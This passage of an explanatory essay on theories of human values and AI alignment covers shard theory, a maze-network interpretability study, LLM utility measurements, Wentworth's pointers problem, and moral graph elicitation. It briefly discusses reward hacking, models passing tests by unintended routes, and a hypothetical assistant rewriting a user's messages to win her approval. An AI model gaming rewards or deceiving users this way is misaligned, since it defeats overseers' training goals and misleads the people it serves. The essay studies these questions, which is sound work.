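$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $R$ the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. Take a robot that is equally likely to put a can in the bin or leave it on the floor, with one adjustable number for each action. It bins the can and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the probability that it bins the next can rises from 50% to about 62%. The reward determines the size of the change, but the network doesn't receive it as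 an input.

Turner grants that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only for binning rubbish, training equally favours an agent that cares about clean floors and one that cares about its reward. Evolution likewise selected people for spreading their genes, but few people have that goal.

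Turner's argument applies less clearly to people than to the robot. In 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world. People do plan, at least for important decisions, and they can learn what their own rewards depend on. He also guesses in a footnote that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He takes this to show that people are weakly motivated by their own experiences, and doesn't equate pleasure with reward. Still, the example makes it harder to claim that people usually want the thing itself.

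Turner later withdrew one of his arguments as it applied to language models. He had assumed that an agent would develop other goals before it learned what reward was. But a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He distinguishes reward optimisation from the more common case in which a model finds an unintended way to pass a test, since that model's goal may be to pass the test and not to increase the reward signal.

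### People as evidence about training

According to CHAI's summary, the theory draws on reinforcement learning and *predictive processing*, the view in neuroscience that the brain constantly predicts its own input. The theory also resembles the older psychology of conditioning. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome that had accompanied their food, and B. F. Skinner showed how rewards and punishments shape what animals do.

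Psychologists used conditioning to explain the behavior of animals and people. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) is about reinforcement learners of any kind, and how the schedule of rewards relates to the values they learn. The host of the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. People are therefore evidence about training. They start with crude rewards for things like sugar and smiles, and often come to care about friends and justice. An engineer who understood how this happens might be able to produce something similar in a machine.

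This gives the theory a different aim from most of its rivals. Schwartz's questionnaires and inverse reinforcement learning are ways of finding out what people value, and shard theory offers no such method. Turner wants to know how to develop good values in an AI. In one essay in the series, he imagines training an AI to care about diamonds by making sure it has the concept of a diamond, then rewarding it when that concept guides its actions. To train an AI to care about Maya's friendships, someone would still have to find out what those friendships mean to her.

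### Genes and the blank slate

Geoffrey Miller, who had urged alignment researchers to consider many kinds of value, objected in October 2022 that shard theory conflicts with behaviour genetics. Researchers in this field often compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation between people. *Heritability* is the proportion of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences explain. A simple estimate is

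$$h^2=2\,(r_{\text{identical}}-r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between twins. If identical twins' political views correlated at 0.40 and fraternal twins' at 0.20, heritability would be 0.40. On the same simple model, growing up in the same family would explain none of the differences, and experiences that the twins don't share, together with measurement error, would explain the other 60%.

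Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, based on more than 14 million twin pairs, which found that traits were 49% heritable on average and that shared upbringing typically had negligible effects. He puts the heritability of political values and the five main personality traits at about 40% each, and cites studies that found religious and moral values heritable too. He concludes that Pope and Turner have reinvented a relatively "blank slate" theory that gives genes too small a role.

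In Pope and Turner's account, genes influence values mainly by affecting how rewarding people find things. If smiles are twice as rewarding for Maya as for her brother, friendships will probably matter more to her, even if neither has a gene for friendship. Miller himself points out that behaviour genetics explains differences between people, not how a trait develops. So a value can be 40% heritable and still be learned through reward.

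Miller also attacks the series' argument that genes can't directly make people fear death, because the concept of death probably forms in an unpredictable place in each brain. He replies that, by the same logic, genes couldn't build a heart or a retina. This comparison doesn't refute the argument, which is only about learned concepts, because hearts develop in a predictable place without learning.

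The weak effect of upbringing is harder to explain. Parents provide much of a child's early reward, so we might expect siblings to acquire similar values. A defender can answer that each child has different friends, teachers and accidents. But if genes can act through reward, and experiences that siblings don't share can explain the remaining differences, the theory fits almost any result from a twin study. A reader who asked for falsifiable predictions was told to test the theory's assumptions, such as whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all. The whole theory is hard to test by experiment because a person's shards depend on her own history of reward. Miller's figures don't refute shard theory, but nobody has shown that inherited differences in reward are large enough to explain those figures.

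### What conditioning leaves out

*Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (Bose, 2024) compares shard theory with standard psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on situations fits what researchers know about conditioning. In a 2016 experiment, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The rewarded colours then caught their attention quickly, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical the brain's reward system uses.

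But conditioning is only one kind of learning, and Bose mainly criticizes shard theory for neglecting deliberate control. For example, someone reaches for a carton of juice, remembers that it belongs to a colleague, and stops. The brain has one network that responds to whatever stands out and another that directs attention according to a person's goals. Bose also doubts that reward always works through concepts, since people can reach for the juice without forming the idea that they like it. Most of the concepts in people's long-term plans probably come from imitating and being taught by other people rather than from direct reward.

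Bose had just finished an undergraduate degree in cognitive science, and the essay reviews existing research without adding new data. It tests Lawrence Chan's nine-thesis summary of the series rather than the original essays. But a commenter who had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience endorsed the essay's account of the brain. He thought shard theory was right about artificial reinforcement learners but wrong about people, who in his view choose explicit goals by a separate process.

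Pope and Turner could describe a dieter's plan to avoid juice as another shard, one that works through planning. This would bring deliberate control into the theory. But if every influence on a decision counts as a shard, the claim that people's decisions come from shards is no longer informative.

### A network that looks for cheese

Shards are easier to look for in an artificial network, because researchers can read and change every number inside it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study supervised by Turner, examined a network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network had 3.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes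 headed for the top right instead.

The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting cheese would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time, eliminating a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance to the cheese predicted the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it. An efficient planner would take the number of steps into account, since walls can make nearby cheese slow to reach. The network seems instead to respond to cheese that looks close, much as a shard responds to a situation.

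Mini and colleagues then found that, in a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could often send the network to a spot with no cheese by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must also have tracked it in ways they hadn't found.

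This is good evidence that one network can contain two goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues, but weaker evidence that reward doesn't become the goal. The network only saw pictures of mazes and had five possible actions, so unlike a system that knows about its own training, it had no opportunity to seek reward separately from cheese or corners.

### Do language models have a single set of preferences?

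A bundle of separate influences might be expected to produce inconsistent choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that larger language models were more consistent than smaller ones. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a utility to every outcome so that

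$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma$ measures how much that utility varies, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. For example, if the parrot has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and another outcome has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8, the model should choose the parrot about 79% of the time.

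The more capable a model was, the better these utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. They asked the models open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

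Some of this consistency may come from the method. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't say that two outcomes were equally good or impossible to compare. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared once they offered it a "no preference" option. Pooling answers from both orders of the options also hides a dependence on context. A model that always picks the first option will look indifferent, even though an irrelevant detail determined every answer.

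The study's most famous result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, depends on a further calculation. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units of each good $X$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

If two goods have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. A difference of 0.58 gives a rate of about 1.8 to 1 if the slope is 1, but about 10 to 1 if the slope is 0.25. So the less a model's preferences depend on the number of lives, the more extreme its exchange rates look. A shocking ratio may partly reflect this insensitivity, which is a different fault from valuing some nationalities far above others.

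Even if the models' preferences are as coherent as the study suggests, this doesn't refute shard theory. The theory predicts differences between situations, and nearly all the study's questions put a model in the same one, comparing two short descriptions. Dong and colleagues did find differences when they changed only the software around a model and observed its behavior on tasks.

One of Mazeika and colleagues' own findings also suggests that coherence has limits. When GPT-4o chose between money now and money later, its answers followed a *hyperbolic* curve, as people's often do, and such curves fit larger models' answers better than smaller models'. Under one such curve, $1,000 today is worth more than $1,100 next month, but $1,000 in twelve months is worth less than $1,100 in thirteen. Someone who discounts money this way will switch to the earlier payment as its date approaches. The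 researchers didn't test whether GPT-4o would do the same.

Shard theorists could also count the coherence as evidence for their theory. Chan's summary includes the thesis that shards capable of planning gradually gain control over the others, so shard theorists would expect a more capable system to be more consistent. But the theory can explain both conflict and coherence, so observing either one gives it little support.

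The similarity between models is a more serious challenge. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, even across model families, and suspect that this is because the models learned from overlapping text before any reinforcement learning. If they are right, language models get many of their preferences by predicting what people write, and reward mostly adjusts those preferences. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this kind of training. Researchers could test how much reward contributes by measuring one model's preferences in several situations, before and after reinforcement learning, and checking whether the rewards predict the changes.

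## Values as part of a person's model of the world

If Maya cares about Ben's happiness and not just his smile, she cares about something she has to infer from evidence such as his face and his messages. Ben's happiness is what statisticians call a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that people's values are mostly about latent variables in their own models of the world. If he is right, stating what Maya values requires stating some of what she believes.

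### Caring about what one can't see

Suppose Ben has moved to another city, and Maya thinks there is a 70% chance that he is happy there. When he is happy, 90% of his messages are cheerful. When he isn't, 60% still are, because he doesn't like to worry her. After a cheerful message, she should believe that he is happy with probability

$$P(\text{happy}\mid\text{cheerful})=\frac{0.7\times 0.9}{0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.6}\approx 0.78$$

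After a gloomy message, Maya's probability that Ben is happy is about 0.37. If a happy Ben is worth 1 to her and an unhappy Ben 0, this probability is also her expected utility. An assistant that tried to raise her expected utility could therefore rewrite Ben's gloomy messages before she read them. Maya would be furious if she found out, because she wanted Ben to be happy, not just to think he was. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974, when he argued that people would not want to spend their lives in a machine that supplied any experience they liked.

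Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner who picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(X)\mid do(a)\right]$$

where $X$ stands for all the variables in her causal model of the world and $do(a)$ means that she brings $a$ about. She never has to calculate the whole of $u$, only how her action would change it. So she can value the happiness of a stranger she will never meet or even think about. Her choices won't reveal this, because nothing she does affects him. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from her mistakes. Here the behaviour is uninformative even though she makes no mistakes.

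Asking a person to rank outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an AI shows her pictures of possible worlds to rank. Some of these worlds include a massacre in a remote country, but she notices it only when the picture includes a news report about mass graves. She ranks the worlds with the report low, and the AI may conclude that she prefers unreported massacres to reported ones. The AI could ask her to rank its actions instead, but then she would have to predict their effects, and some actions may not fit into her model of the world. A premodern thinker's model, for example, had no place for genetic engineering.

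### When the AI has a different model

A patient in 1700 might want his doctors to keep his four humours in balance. Nothing in an AI's modern model of the body corresponds to the humours. If the AI adopts the patient's model, it will bleed him, but if it keeps its own, his wish doesn't refer to anything.

Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. In 2020 he considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment. Philosophers have long asked how words refer to things, and in 2011 Peter de Blanc described a similar difficulty for an agent that replaces its own model of the world with a better one. Wentworth showed that the problem also arises between a person and a machine, even if the person reasons perfectly.

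The AI could adopt a person's beliefs along with her values. This is reasonable from her point of view, since she has no reason to trust a plan that depends on beliefs she doesn't share. But the AI would then still treat the patient in 1700 with bloodletting. It could instead use the beliefs he would hold after learning more, but then it would need a theory of idealisation, which faces all the difficulties of Yudkowsky's proposal.

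Wentworth has since looked for variables that different minds are bound to share. *Natural Latents* (2025), which he wrote with David Lorell, gives two conditions. The bias of a bent coin meets both for two batches of 1,000 flips, because it accounts for everything the batches have in common and can be estimated from either batch alone to within about three percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell prove that when a variable meets both conditions, an agent can count on being able to translate it into the model of another agent that makes the same predictions, which isn't guaranteed otherwise.

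Ben's happiness meets the second condition poorly because he hides it, so no single message reveals much. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for relying on examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and rarely dealing with friendship, loyalty or goodness. A discussion below that essay suggests why these concepts may be harder. One reader asked why people don't call it dishonest to set an ant trap, which fools the ants into carrying poison home. Another answered that "dishonest" partly means that the act is bad. If so, an AI would have to know something about what people value before it could find the concept of honesty, and looking for patterns that help it predict the world wouldn't be enough.

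Language models have made part of this problem much easier, since a current model will readily explain why rewriting Ben's messages doesn't give Maya what she wants. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) recalls that as late as 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated whether AI would ever understand human values. But a system can understand that a cheerful message doesn't make Ben happy without caring whether he is. If its training rewards whatever Maya approves of, the reward depends on her estimate of Ben's happiness, and the system can earn it by making his messages cheerful. Its designers would still need a way to identify the system's concept of Ben's happiness and make the training depend on that concept.

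### Learning about one's own values

People are sometimes wrong about what they value. Someone may study law for years and then say that she only thought she wanted to be a lawyer. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), also by Wentworth and Lorell, takes such remarks literally. It treats a person's values as another latent variable in her model of the world. In this account, she has beliefs about her values and revises those beliefs using reward, such as a feeling of pleasure or disgust, as evidence. Sotala and the shard theorists instead think that reward creates a person's values.

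Suppose a tourist in Mexico City tries a dish called escamoles and enjoys it, so she concludes that she values it. Then she hears that escamoles are ant larvae, feels sick, and lowers her estimate of how much she values the dish. When someone tells her that escamoles are very healthy, she raises her estimate again without feeling anything new, because she already believes that she values health. Finally, it occurs to her that people have an inborn aversion to putting insects in their mouths. She would probably have felt disgusted whether or not the dish was bad by her own values, so her disgust is only weak evidence that the dish is bad.

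Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. Lorell compares it to seeing a wet pavement and noticing that the sprinklers are on, which makes rain a less likely cause. To use invented numbers, suppose the tourist starts with a 30% probability that escamoles are bad by her values, and that she has an 80% chance of feeling disgust if they are and a 10% chance if they aren't. Her disgust then raises the probability to 77%. If she also accounts for an aversion that has a 90% chance of causing disgust by itself, her disgust raises the probability only from 30% to 32%.

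*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) asks what her beliefs are about, and answers that a person has values to the extent that a single consistent set of valuations gives a compact explanation of her brain's reward signals. She can discover things about her values just as readers can discover things about Harry Potter, although he exists only in books and films. If someone's rewards change for years after she has a child, her values have changed. If she always thought she wanted power but feels queasy when she first has to trample on somebody to get it, she has learned something about the values she already had. Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as a fault in the reward signal rather than a change in values, much as a viewer whose television screen suddenly turns half blue assumes that the set is faulty.

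Wentworth and Lorell admit that reward signals might not have a compact explanation, in which case a sceptic about values would be right. Readers raised other difficulties. Some drug users say that they love the drug, and one commenter argued that people call the rush a fault only if they dislike the thought of themselves pursuing it. Another reader, responding to the essay on not knowing our own values, thought that a teenager's values mature like wine, rather than being there all along for her to discover. When salt-deprived rats start to like salt, the change can be described as a new value or as an unchanging preference for having the right amount of salt in the body. Wentworth and Lorell would choose whichever description compresses the rewards better. This rule is clear, but nobody can yet apply it to a person's whole life, so for now it settles few disputes about what someone really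 values.

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth suggests that people can test what they value by imagining something and noticing how much they yearn for it. He distinguishes these values from "goodness", meaning whatever parents, teachers and others say people should value. A reader replied that he firmly values helping sick friends but feels no yearning when he imagines doing their grocery shopping. Perhaps he yearns for his friends to recover, but then the test depends heavily on how one describes the act. Another reader asked about a sadist who yearns to torture animals. Wentworth answered that if nearly everyone enjoyed this, then by their own values people should do it. The theory may therefore describe what people want, but an engineer would need a further reason to build a system that helps them get it.

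### Predicting values from other values

The tourist raised her opinion of escamoles when she heard that they were healthy, without tasting them again. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) builds a theory on changes of this kind. De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, first presented the argument at a machine-learning workshop in 2023.

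He starts from what he calls the *value generalisation problem*. People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to show. For instance, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Let $V$ assign a value to every outcome a person cares about, and let $S$ be the part of $V$ that the person has communicated. An AI can agree with the person about everything in $S$ and still be wrong about the rest of $V$, which includes new technologies and disasters that have never happened. Statistics sometimes help, as when Spotify recommends a band because similar listeners enjoy it. They help much less when the situation is very personal, and not at all when there are no earlier cases. The problem also gets worse as an AI becomes able to affect more outcomes.

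But people solve this problem all the time. De Font-Reaulx knows nothing about Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described how people explain one desire by a more basic one. If a man is asked why he exercises, he will mention his health. If he is then asked why he wants health, he will reply that sickness is painful. If he is asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason.

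De Font-Reaulx combines this with *Bayesian theory of mind*, a family of models from cognitive science that infer the beliefs and desires behind an action. When a shopper picks up a tin of anchovies, he may want anchovies, or he may think the tin contains tuna. If an observer knows that he hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely. De Font-Reaulx proposes to make the same kind of inference from one value to another. A utility function can't support this inference because it leaves out reasons, such as that a woman values a flu vaccination because she values staying free of flu. Inverse reinforcement learning also leaves out these reasons, and may conclude that she finds injections rewarding.

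### A small network

De Font-Reaulx represents a person's beliefs as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability given its causes. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

In his simple version, the impact of $o$ on $x$ is the expected value of $x$ and its absence if $o$ happens, minus the same quantity if $o$ doesn't happen. This reduces to

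$$\text{Impact}(o,x)=\left[V(x)-V(\neg x)\right]\left[P(x\mid o)-P(x\mid\neg o)\right]$$

where $\neg$ means "not". The probabilities have to reflect what $o$ would cause. Vaccinated people may be healthier partly because careful people get vaccinated, and the vaccine shouldn't get credit for that.

Suppose Miriam's sister is getting married in January. Being at the wedding is worth 100 to Miriam. Avoiding flu is worth 20 in itself, and a sore arm −4. Let the absence of each outcome be worth 0. She thinks that she has a 95% chance of getting to the wedding if she avoids flu and 35% if she doesn't. So avoiding flu is worth

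$$V(\text{no flu})=20+100\times(0.95-0.35)=80$$

She also thinks that the vaccine would raise her chance of avoiding flu from 80% to 90%, and that it has a 50% chance of giving her a sore arm, which she otherwise wouldn't get. The vaccination is then worth

$$V(\text{vaccination})=80\times 0.1-4\times 0.5=6$$

Changing one belief can change what she wants, although her ends stay the same.

| What Miriam believes | Value of avoiding flu | Value of the vaccination |
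|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 6 |
| The vaccine raises her chance of avoiding flu by only 1 point | 80 | −1.2 |
| Her sister has moved the wedding to June, so flu won't affect it | 20 | 0 |

In the second case she would rather skip the appointment, and in the third she is indifferent. An AI that had only seen her get vaccinated in earlier years would probably book another appointment in all three cases. The network also covers things she has never heard of. If a company invents a nasal spray that works as well as the vaccine and doesn't hurt, the spray is worth 8 to her, and the AI can work this out before she has chosen one.

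Setting the value of an absence, such as *not* avoiding flu, to 0, as above, avoids counting each difference twice. Computing that value with the formula instead would double the result at every intermediate step in a chain. De Font-Reaulx offers the formula as a simple proposal, and a working system would probably need a better one.

Finding the right network in the first place is harder. Miriam's wish for protection from flu comes to 8, which could be 80 × 0.1 or 16 × 0.5. In the second case she cares much less about flu but has a very high opinion of the vaccine. Both networks predict that she will get vaccinated, but only the first predicts that she will skip a crowded party the week before the wedding. The AI could ask her how well she thinks the vaccine works, which helps if she answers accurately. Otherwise Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns, with her beliefs as one more unknown.

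### Do people's values work like this?

De Font-Reaulx relies on existing studies that support parts of the theory and reports no experiment of his own. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving around obstacles towards one of several possible goals. People's guesses about the goal closely matched the predictions of a Bayesian model that assumed the figure was planning efficiently. This is good evidence about how people interpret actions, but the experiment didn't test inferences from one value to another.

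He also claims "overwhelming empirical support" from neuroscience for the view that the brain calculates expected value. The brain clearly does make such calculations, but they don't guide everything an animal does. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. The rats pressed less, as the formula predicts. But Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing. Something similar can happen with people's values, as it did with the man who once baked bread with his grandmother. A network that derived his interest in bread from her company would wrongly predict that he would lose interest when she died.

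### Ghosts and football

The two accounts fit together well when somebody wants one thing as a means to another and the first thing doesn't exist. Wentworth's problem arises for the patient in 1700 because the humours correspond to nothing in the world. But he wanted them balanced for the sake of his health, so the AI can remove them from his network and look after his health directly.

This doesn't work if he wants the non-existent thing for its own sake. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts and wants them to actually be happy. Say Walter leaves a lamp on every night so that his late wife's ghost won't be lonely. The system that manages his house has no ghosts in its model, and it could save him money by switching the lamp off. It might keep his value in the form "if there is a ghost, keep it company", but if it is sure there is no ghost, that gives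 it no reason to leave the lamp on. According to Wentworth, the human concept of a ghost probably doesn't refer to anything in the world, so solving the pointers problem would reveal that the value has no object, but not what to do next.

De Font-Reaulx leaves a related question open. If someone smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, should an AI help him smoke, or do what he would want if he knew better? If Walter stopped believing in ghosts, he might want the lamp off, or he might want it on in memory of his wife. His present network doesn't contain the answer. The system doesn't need one in this case, because the lamp is Walter's and the electricity costs very little. It would need an answer if he wanted to leave his house to the ghost instead of to his children.

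Values that people hold for no further reason also limit de Font-Reaulx's theory. He denies that human values are irreducibly complex, but his argument shows only that many of them depend on others. When Yudkowsky imagined 245 components of value, he meant things that people want for their own sake. In the formula these are the intrinsic values $r(o)$, which the AI has to know before it can calculate anything else. De Font-Reaulx suggests that they come from a basic capacity to evaluate experiences as good or bad, but he doesn't say what that capacity responds to, and he doubts that it responds only to pleasure and pain. Wentworth and Lorell would look for evidence in the person's reactions, including reactions to imagined cases, which at least gives the AI a starting point. If the AI knows that a football fan wants Liverpool to win, it can predict that she wants the striker's ankle to heal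 before Saturday, but the rest of her network may not explain why she supports Liverpool and not Everton.

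## Values as what a person attends to in a meaningful choice

When researchers ask people about their values, they tend to get single words such as "loyalty", or rules and slogans. An AI system that asked a football fan what she values for its own sake could get the same kind of answer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) present an interview designed to get past such answers, and a definition of values to go with it. Klingefjord and Edelman work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group. OpenAI, where Lowe had earlier helped to build InstructGPT, funded the project.

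### From philosophy to a list

The definition draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who in 1977 described how people use their values as a language for judging options, so that one seems noble and another base. Following him, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant to catch up with a dear friend will check that it is open and look for a place intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy is a value here, because it reflects something the person cherishes, while the opening hours matter only as a means.

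A program can't yet make much use of this, so Klingefjord and colleagues turned to psychological research on how people search through options, which models a choice as a series of small comparisons. What a person pays attention to during these comparisons reveals her criteria, which the researchers call *attentional policies*. A policy is *constitutive* if she considers attending to that criterion part of living well. They define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

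Defining values by what a person attends to makes them much more specific than words like "honesty". Of three people who value honesty, one attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how his listener might misunderstand him, and a third to whether her words feel true to her. This format records three different values, while a questionnaire might record them as one.

Ruth Chang, another philosopher, explained how conflicting values fit together. When honesty conflicts with tact, a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the other person, may explain when each should come first. Taylor adds that a new value can correct an error or omission in an old one. David Velleman's contribution is less clear. Klingefjord and colleagues cite him as an inspiration for their general conception of values, and *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper they helped write, credits him with the view that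 values are considerations that remain good from many standpoints.

The philosophers were describing how people reflect on their lives. Klingefjord and colleagues needed something a language model could collect in 15 minutes, so they reduced a value to a short list and moral growth to a question about a story. This leaves out some of what the philosophers described. Taylor thought that putting a deep evaluation into words partly shapes it, which is a reason to be careful about who suggests the words.

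### The interview

The procedure, *moral graph elicitation*, begins with a question that someone might ask ChatGPT. Participants chose one of three: a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, a user asking what weapons the rioters had at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, or a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asking what she should do. Participants then had to say what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, not whether, for example, abortion is wrong.

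GPT-4 conducted the interviews. It usually began by asking what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If she answered with a rule or slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable. If she got stuck, it could ask for a story from her own life or about someone she admires. It then checked that the things she listed mattered to her in themselves, and wrote a *values card* with a title, a short summary and the list. She could ask for changes until she was satisfied. 97% of participants got a card.

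Klingefjord and colleagues publish one interview in full. Their software had rated this participant's first answer the most ideological of all the first answers about abortion. She wrote that the girl shouldn't have an abortion, because life is sacred to God, the baby has a soul, and it would be murder. The chatbot then asked about her own experience. She said she had once thought she was pregnant at college, and would have had an abortion because she was mostly concerned with herself. Her faith had matured since then, and she now thinks about how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance.

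The chatbot used this to write a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists things to attend to, such as actions that fit those beliefs and feelings of loyalty and blessing. The woman accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians".

Different people often produce nearly the same card, so the software merges two cards if people following either one would attend to exactly the same things. Afterwards, 95% of participants said that the merged card represented them well.

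### Which value is wiser?

A chatbot needs a way to choose which card in a collection to follow. Klingefjord and colleagues asked which values are wiser rather than holding a vote on the cards, because a vote favours whatever most people already think and ignores what some of them have learned. By their definition, a person considers value $a$ wiser than value $b$ in a context if, once she has learned to choose by $a$, she no longer needs $b$ there. This may be because $a$ clarifies what was important about $b$, or because it balances $b$ with other concerns.

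Most people would find that question baffling, so GPT-4 turned it into stories. In one about motivation, the narrator believed in discipline and forced himself to stick to routines, which left him exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led him to read for hours, and he realised that curiosity works better than force. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

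If most readers agreed, the software drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context. The first report on the study, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), says the team dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Some pairs of values got no arrow. For example, participants didn't think a parent became wiser by moving from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment, since both matter and she had only changed her focus.

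The cards and arrows form the *moral graph*. To find the best card for a context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the algorithm with which Google first ranked web pages. Up to a constant factor, its usual version gives card $v$ the score

$$s(v)=1+0.85\sum_{u\to v}\frac{s(u)}{n(u)}$$

where the sum covers every card $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n(u)$ is the number of arrows that leave $u$. In the abortion case, participants thought it wiser to help the girl find mentors than to give her a list of viewpoints, and wiser still to help her think critically about those viewpoints. Suppose that three cards have arrows to the mentor card, and that the mentor card has one arrow to critical thinking. The three cards score 1 each, the mentor card scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55, and critical thinking scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02.

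So critical thinking wins, although only one arrow reaches it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking that person the same question. It's a good way to find expertise if people can recognise someone wiser than themselves. But a single mistaken arrow out of a popular card can also decide the result, so the result depends heavily on whether the stories are fair. The method also assumes that if $a$ is wiser than $b$ and $b$ is wiser than $c$, then $a$ is wiser than $c$. Klingefjord and colleagues think this holds for at least one step and want more research on longer chains.

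### What 500 Americans made of it

The study recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes and together produced a graph with 85 cards and 100 arrows. They seldom disagreed openly about an arrow's direction. In the first report, 71 possible arrows had enough votes to judge, and the team dropped only two of them over disagreement about which value was wiser.

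In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans endorsed their cards even more strongly than Democrats did. It also found cases where a Republican and a Democrat started from different cards and agreed that a third was wiser than either.

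For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two studies of 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Anthropic had used it to collect principles for a chatbot from the public. The moral graph process scored higher on every question they compared. This is encouraging, but the two processes differ in so many ways that we can't tell whether the definition of values made the difference. Someone who has spent 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer will probably feel better represented than someone who has clicked through strangers' comments, whatever theory the interviewer uses.

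The software showed participants their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their card's position was fair. Elsewhere in the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues cite the same result as showing that 89% of the people with a less wise card endorsed the winning card over their own. That is a different claim, because participants could think their card's position was fair and still prefer their card to the winning one.

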